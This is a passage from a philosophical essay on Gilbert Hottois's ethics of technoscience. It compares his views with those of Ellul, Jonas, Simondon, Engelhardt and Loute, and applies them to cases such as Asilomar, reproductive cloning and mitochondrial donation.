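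Ellul gave his critics many reasons to call him fatalistic. He wrote that he saw no sign, except in print, of any change to the technical order, and that non-Western peoples had lost the race to adapt before it began. Matlack (2015), a sympathetic reader, grants that Ellul can sound fatalistic and attributes some of the gloom to the early 1950s, when the war was recent and the atomic age had just begun. But the period can't explain all of it, because Ellul was still calling a technical culture impossible in the late 1980s.

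It is nevertheless misleading to call Ellul a technophobe, since he did not assume that technique was to blame for people's unease. In *The Technological System*, he grants that Swedish planners had made Stockholm an agreeable city by thoroughly technical means. He still noticed a certain anxiety there, as if people were wondering what came after paradise, but he admitted that he could not tell whether technique or ordinary human dissatisfaction was the cause.

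Hottois is least fair to Ellul when he describes Ellul's way out of technical society as a return to tradition, specifically to Christian culture. In the interview *Jacques Ellul* (Christianity Today, 1984), Ellul said that hope was central to his work and named Kierkegaard and Karl Barth among the writers he had read closely. Like them, he distrusted comfortable Christian societies, and he argued in *The Subversion of Christianity* that the church had betrayed its message by turning it into a culture. He hoped that faith would free individuals within a technical society, and did not expect an older society to return. This position is more serious than nostalgia, although it gives a government little help in deciding which research to allow.

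## Whether such a process can be steered

Hottois thought that the technical imperative lay outside ethics, so there would be no point in addressing moral rules to technique itself. Such rules can apply only to people, and on his account people do not control the process as a whole. He still ended *Le signe et la technique* with a section on ethics, and he later wrote at length about bioethics. In 1984 he mainly wanted to protect something from technoscience, but he later came to welcome much of its growth and wanted to help people live with it.

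### Prudence in 1984

Hottois rejected two simple responses to the autonomy of technique: refusing technique wholesale, and surrendering to what he called "transcendance noire" (black transcendence). He defined this, in words Goffi quotes, as the "blind and mute" engendering of the future. Transcendence usually means rising above the human condition towards something higher, such as God. Hottois's version is black in that nobody can see where it leads.

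Goffi points out that surrender to technique is hard to state consistently, because anyone who announces that humanity's destiny is to follow technique wherever it goes has given humanity a destiny again. That is the anthropocentrism Hottois was trying to escape, so a consistent supporter would have to follow technique without announcing it.

Hottois recommended resistance without illusions. He wanted to preserve "ethicity" (*éthicité*), the capacity to be ethically sensitive at all, rather than any particular moral code. A drug that left a patient unable to care whether anything was right or wrong would destroy ethicity, but one that only changed the patient's opinion of euthanasia would not. Protecting this capacity is sensible because people who still have it can correct a bad code. It is also the minimum they need to keep judging what technique does to them.

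Prudence is the virtue that protects ethicity. Goffi presents a choice between power, which realises every possibility but eliminates humanity, and prudence guided by love, which preserves humanity but eliminates possibilities. In practice, prudence requires close attention to how people use a technique. Doctors have tested propranolol, a blood-pressure drug, for weakening the emotional force of traumatic memories. It might relieve an assault victim, but it might also dull the attacker's remorse. A prudent society would have no reason to ban the drug, though it might well refuse to allow its use for dulling remorse.

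This advice is hard to reconcile with the claim, which Goffi also attributes to Hottois, that every possibility will one day be realised. If that were literally true, prudence could at most delay possibilities, not eliminate them. Delay has some value, since it may give researchers time to learn how to make a technique safer, but Hottois asked for more. His advice makes sense only if the claim describes a tendency that people can sometimes resist, which is how he put it in 1990.

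The literal forecast also has a logical problem, since some possibilities exclude others. Humanity cannot both keep its ethical sensitivity for ever and lose it next century. Some possibilities will therefore remain unrealised whatever anyone does, and part of prudence is choosing which ones. Both could happen only if humanity divided, with some populations keeping this sensitivity and others losing it.

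### The quarrel with Jonas

Hottois's criterion for protecting ethicity was the maintenance of an authentically human life on earth. He presumably borrowed the phrase from Hans Jonas (1903–1993), a German-born philosopher whose *The Imperative of Responsibility* appeared in 1979. Gnahy's *Hottoisian Accompaniment of Technoscience* quotes Jonas as telling people to act so that the effects of their actions were compatible with the "permanence of an authentically human life on earth".

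Jonas and Hottois both meant more than the survival of the species. In a passage reproduced by the Académie de Besançon (2022), Jonas says that the integrity of the human essence is at stake as well as physical survival. He proposed using fear as a guide, because people discover what they value in humanity when they foresee its distortion. Goffi admits that Hottois's version is hard to define, but suggests that Hottois may have wanted to preserve what Karl Jaspers called limit situations, such as death and guilt, which people must face and cannot solve.

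The two criteria could lead to different decisions. Jonas protected a human essence that he thought was already complete, whereas ethicity is a capacity that beings with very different bodies might have. For example, editing an embryo to prevent a blood disease would alter the human inheritance without obviously threatening anyone's moral sensitivity.

By the 1990s Hottois had turned against Jonas. Jonas had based the duty to leave human nature alone on the claim that evolution had been working towards humanity, which Hottois attacked in *Une analyse critique du néo-finalisme dans la philosophie de H. Jonas* (1994). If evolution is far from over, as Hottois had argued in 1990, it would be strange for humanity to have nothing left to do but preserve itself unaltered. He also found a contradiction in Jonas, who held that human beings stand above the rest of nature because they can freely set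 ends, yet forbade them to set ends that would change their own condition.

This second objection is weaker than it looks. Laws against selling oneself into slavery restrict freedom to preserve it, and few people find them contradictory. Hottois grants that a free being can coherently refuse to destroy its own freedom, but says it is difficult to specify which acts would destroy it. That is a fair criticism of Jonas, but Hottois had been just as vague about ethicity.

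Hottois also had a more practical, political worry about Jonas's argument, which was addressed to an elite who would understand the danger and impose the remedy. Hottois thought this encouraged distrust of democracy, and that governments following Jonas would have to ban large areas of advanced research or suspend them indefinitely. He conceded that some of Jonas's warnings were justified.

Two years later, in *Éthique de la responsabilité et éthique de la conviction*, Hottois (1996) also accused Jonas of passing off an ethics of conviction as an ethics of responsibility. The sociologist Max Weber had distinguished the two: the first means keeping faith with a value whatever happens, and the second means answering for consequences and accepting compromise.

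The accusation is only partly fair. Jonas cared intensely about consequences, since his method depends on foreseeing them. Having an unconditional aim doesn't prove the charge either, because Hottois himself explains that Weber's responsible politician has one too, the greatness of the nation. The charge does fit Jonas's unwillingness to weigh the human essence against anything else. But Hottois ends the same article with what he calls a conviction of his own, that research serves humanity's power to surpass itself without limit. This is no easier to test than Jonas's belief in a finished human essence.

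### Accompaniment

Hottois's preferred model was the Asilomar affair. In July 1974 eleven geneticists published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues to suspend certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. Some of these used *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and nobody knew whether an altered strain might infect people or upset an ecosystem. In February 1975 participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, replaced the moratorium with containment rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. They said the rules would need continual revision as research revealed the actual risks.

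Weber had assigned scientists to the ethics of conviction because he thought they owed loyalty only to the truth. Hottois replied that research now acts on the world, so scientists must also answer for its consequences. He added that they are usually the best experts on the risks of their work, and often the only ones. But they also want the work to continue, and knowing how a bacterium spreads does not qualify anyone to decide how much risk people living nearby should bear. Hottois himself observes that the geneticists at Asilomar never asked whether recombining DNA was legitimate in itself, a question raised only by people outside science.

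As Hottois understood it, bioethics brings those people in. Gnahy explains that "accompaniment" entered medical vocabulary in the 1980s and 1990s as a term for care of the dying in which the carer follows the patient's pace and direction. Hottois's version for technoscience relies on committees where each discipline keeps its own methods, and where religious traditions, philosophies and interest groups all have a voice. He wanted their conclusions to stay open to revision. He pointed out that research has often made a standard out of date by the time such a varied group agrees on it, and that the public takes even longer to absorb the change.

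The medical comparison is awkward because a dying patient has wishes that deserve respect, while technoscience has none. A committee that adapts to the pace of research may end up serving the researchers instead of the people their work affects. Case-by-case review also does nothing to prevent a gradual loss of values through a series of approved changes. To guard against this, a committee would have to judge the accumulated result from time to time, but Hottois's procedures, as Gnahy describes them, do not include such a stage.

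Accompaniment has an aim. Hottois said in 1995 that the essential thing was to safeguard effective freedom and extend it to every individual. Gnahy interprets this too narrowly as "morphological freedom", the right to alter one's own body at will, which the transhumanist Anders Sandberg defends. Someone who cannot get malaria drugs has little effective freedom, and in 2004 Hottois called unequal access to drugs for malaria and AIDS a problem of justice.

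### A technical culture and many technical futures

Hottois drew on two philosophers who were friendlier to technique than Ellul or Heidegger. Gilbert Simondon (1924–1989), a French philosopher of technology, blamed hostility to machines on an outdated culture. He thought educated people still pictured technique as a huge toolbox, although it had become a network that surrounded them. Specialists understood this network, while everyone else felt alienated. Ellul thought a technical culture was impossible, but Simondon thought it was merely missing and wanted a public education effort comparable to the eighteenth-century *Encyclopédie*.

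Accompaniment needs something like this, since members of a committee on genetic testing cannot contribute much unless they know that a harmful variant of the BRCA1 gene raises a woman's risk of breast cancer without making the disease certain. In his lecture *La technoscience*, however, Hottois argues that Simondon did not go far enough. Simondon wanted technique to transform the environment while human beings changed only through culture. He was writing before biomedical research allowed people to work directly on the brain and the genome.

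H. Tristram Engelhardt (1941–2018), an American physician and philosopher, had no such reservation. He distinguished persons, who can choose freely, from human beings, who have a particular kind of body. Persons may therefore judge their human bodies unsatisfactory and plan to change them. Those who share values can form communities, and each community can develop different techniques. Engelhardt thought that, over a long period, several species might descend from ours.

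In 1990 Hottois used the technical splitting of the species to show that a society without domination could still go badly wrong. But in the lecture he speaks of transcending the human species in the plural, and associates the prospect with hope, adventure and wonder.

He also reports an argument from Jean-François Lyotard that poses a problem for Engelhardt. If technoscience can master the nervous system and the genetic code as parts of nature, it can also master the capacities that make someone an autonomous person. Engelhardt's scheme relies on consent, but a community that engineered its members to be content with its rules would always have their consent. This kind of pluralism therefore needs some protection for the ability to refuse, which is close to what Hottois had tried to protect as ethicity.

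Hottois closes the lecture by setting three limits of his own on technical change. It should reduce suffering, including that of other animals, and preserve the diversity of living things, cultures and techniques. It must not produce a chaos in which the strongest eliminates everyone else. These limits can conflict, and Hottois does not rank them. Cochlear implants, for example, let many deaf children hear speech, but some Deaf people, who do not regard deafness as suffering, fear that routine implantation will destroy their languages and communities. Preventing domination also requires some authority above the communities, but he warns that no single conception of reason may use its position to dominate the rest.

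In a later survey of the word "technoscience", Hottois (2018) claimed that "a plural subject in need of a moral conscience" conducts research and development. Unlike blind growth, a subject can answer for what it does. But a subject made up of many laboratories, firms and governments has no single mind to hold a conscience, so committees have to serve partly as its conscience. Chinese investigators found that He Jiankui had forged the ethical approval for his edited embryos. Committees need the support of inspectors and penalties because researchers can bypass them so easily.

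### What Hottois kept in 2017

In a 2017 postface to the reissue of *Le signe et la technique*, Hottois sorts his earlier views into "consonances" and "dissonances". He counts his unchanged questions and criticisms as consonances, and his abandonment of an "essentialist and literary" philosophical style as a dissonance.

Philosophers who write about technique in an essentialist way treat vaccines, telephones and bombs as expressions of one nature with one tendency. A philosopher who stops doing this has to ask what each technique does and who uses it, as a bioethics committee would. It then becomes harder to claim that technique as such is autonomous, or to appeal to a fixed human essence, an appeal Hottois had already rejected when he criticised Jonas.

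The rest of the postface concerns transhumanism, which Hottois defined elsewhere as encouraging the voluntary and indefinite enhancement of individuals' physical, cognitive and emotional capacities by material technologies. He had come to interpret it sympathetically but did not adopt it himself. One heading in the postface refers to its "supposedly good" will.

Loute (2026), in *Critique de l'éthique au futur*, an article in the journal *Sens public*, argues that this sympathy led Hottois to overlook the ethical problems that already arise in laboratories and early use, because he said almost nothing about actual devices. Promises about future technology are used to attract money and influence policy, but according to Loute, Hottois set their content aside and kept only the general idea of an open future in which humanity goes on improving itself.

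Loute also argues that the remaining story is less empty than it looks, because it assumes that every technical potential will eventually be realised. Loute identifies this assumption, a new version of the old maxim, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", and asks in what sense a possibility that must come about is still only a possibility. The criticism goes a little too far. Bostrom's conjecture applies only to important basic capabilities, and only if development does not effectively cease. Hottois, in the passages Loute quotes, attributes the assumption to transhumanists and calls their story a bet or hypothesis.

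Hottois died in 2019 and could not reply, but he had already explained why he avoided discussing the latest devices. In a 2017 passage that Loute quotes, he says that speculating about recent innovations is another way of avoiding serious philosophical work on transhumanist ideas. He likewise dismisses short-term prophecy and catalogues of coming inventions in *Esquisse d'une caractérisation philosophique du transhumanisme* (2015). A 2018 review in *La Vie des idées* admired his approach for deflating a subject that other philosophers had treated with alarm.

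Hottois also considered interests and politics. *Humanisme, transhumanisme, posthumanisme* (Hottois, 2013) discusses ethical, social and political objections from people who broadly share the transhumanist outlook. *Philosophie et idéologies trans/posthumanistes* (Hottois, 2017) devotes a chapter to social and political issues, and Loute quotes him admitting in that book that much of the literature serves particular economic and political interests.

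Loute's main point still holds despite these replies. The American company Theranos raised more than 700 million dollars by promising to run many blood tests on a few drops of blood, which its machines could not reliably do. A philosopher who declined to discuss particular devices would have had nothing to say about it. Hottois (2010) recommended examining any novelty through many different thought experiments, because each person's assumptions are limited, but no thought experiment shows whether a machine works. A review committee could have found out by asking for the test results. Loute's criticism therefore counts much more against Hottois's treatment of transhumanism than against accompaniment.

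Loute makes a similar complaint about robot ethics, where some philosophers want to prepare for autonomous machines as an inevitable future. Citing Paul Dumouchel and Luisa Damiano, he objects that the word "inevitable" distracts from the present political question of whether delegating decisions to machines concentrates power among their programmers and owners. Preparing for something requires only a reasonable chance that it will happen, so robot ethicists could stop calling these machines inevitable and keep most of their programme, but they would still have to answer the question about power.

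### Bans, moratoria and review

These positions have different consequences for reproductive cloning. Almost everyone can support a ban while the procedure is likely to harm the child. If cloning became safe, Jonas would still object, because he thought a clone would know too much about its predecessor's life to discover its own freely. The Hottois of 1984 would have to ask whether cloning damages anyone's ethical sensitivity, which is unclear. The later Hottois would want to reopen the question, so for him even a strict ban would be provisional.

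How long a moratorium lasts depends on the condition for ending it. The one before Asilomar lasted about seven months and ended with rules for safer work. Researchers might one day meet the safety condition that the 2015 summit set for heritable genome editing. But a society with many religions and philosophies may never reach the broad agreement that the summit also called for, and the moratorium would then become the kind of indefinite suspension that Hottois feared would follow from Jonas's ideas. Anyone who accepts Hottois's pluralism needs a less demanding condition, such as a vote after public debate.

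Britain's treatment of mitochondrial donation is close to what he meant by accompaniment. Mitochondria are cell structures with some DNA of their own, and faults in that DNA can cause fatal disease. Doctors can combine the parents' nuclear DNA with healthy mitochondria from a donor's egg. Parliament legalised this in 2015, and a regulator considers each patient's application separately. In 2025, doctors in Newcastle reported eight births. Daughters can pass the donated mitochondria on to their own children, so the regulator is supervising a heritable change.

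The same technique shows the limits of letting each community decide. The United States Congress has in effect blocked it since 2015, but a New York doctor treated a Jordanian couple in Mexico, and their son was born in 2016. Engelhardt's principle of consent cannot settle such cases either, because the parents consented but the child, who will live with the result, could not.
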